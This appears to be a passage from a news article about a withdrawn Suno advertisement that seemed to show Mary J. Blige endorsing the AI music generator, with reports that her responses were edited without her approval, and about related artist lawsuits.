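On August 30, 2026, two months after Bridges spoke to Von, an advertisement appeared that seemed to show the R&B singer Mary J. Blige endorsing Suno. The 30-second spot looks like candid footage of Blige in a studio, where a producer shows her how the program works. She says she doesn't know what the others are talking about and would like to learn, then calls what she has heard "pretty dope". Stereogum also found a version in which she says "I like help". It expressed dismay that a singer admired for her raw, human voice would advertise an AI music generator.

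By September 4 Suno had withdrawn the campaign. The company said it had made a deal with someone "who presented themselves as Ms. Blige's official representative", and that it stopped the advertisement when it learned this was false and that she was uncomfortable. STAR 94.1 reports that the advertisers had edited her responses to make her seem supportive and she never approved the result. Blige hadn't commented publicly by then.

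Suno may well have been defrauded, but its statement doesn't explain who filmed Blige or what she thought the footage was for. She could have been curious about the program, and even liked it, without agreeing to advertise it. Musicians make a similar distinction about their records, which they put on YouTube for people to hear, not for Suno to train on.

Suno apparently didn't check with Blige before putting her in an advertisement, although it requires ordinary subscribers to prove that a voice is theirs before the program will imitate it. Two days after the advertisement appeared, Jason Isbell and three other artists filed their lawsuit over the use of their names.
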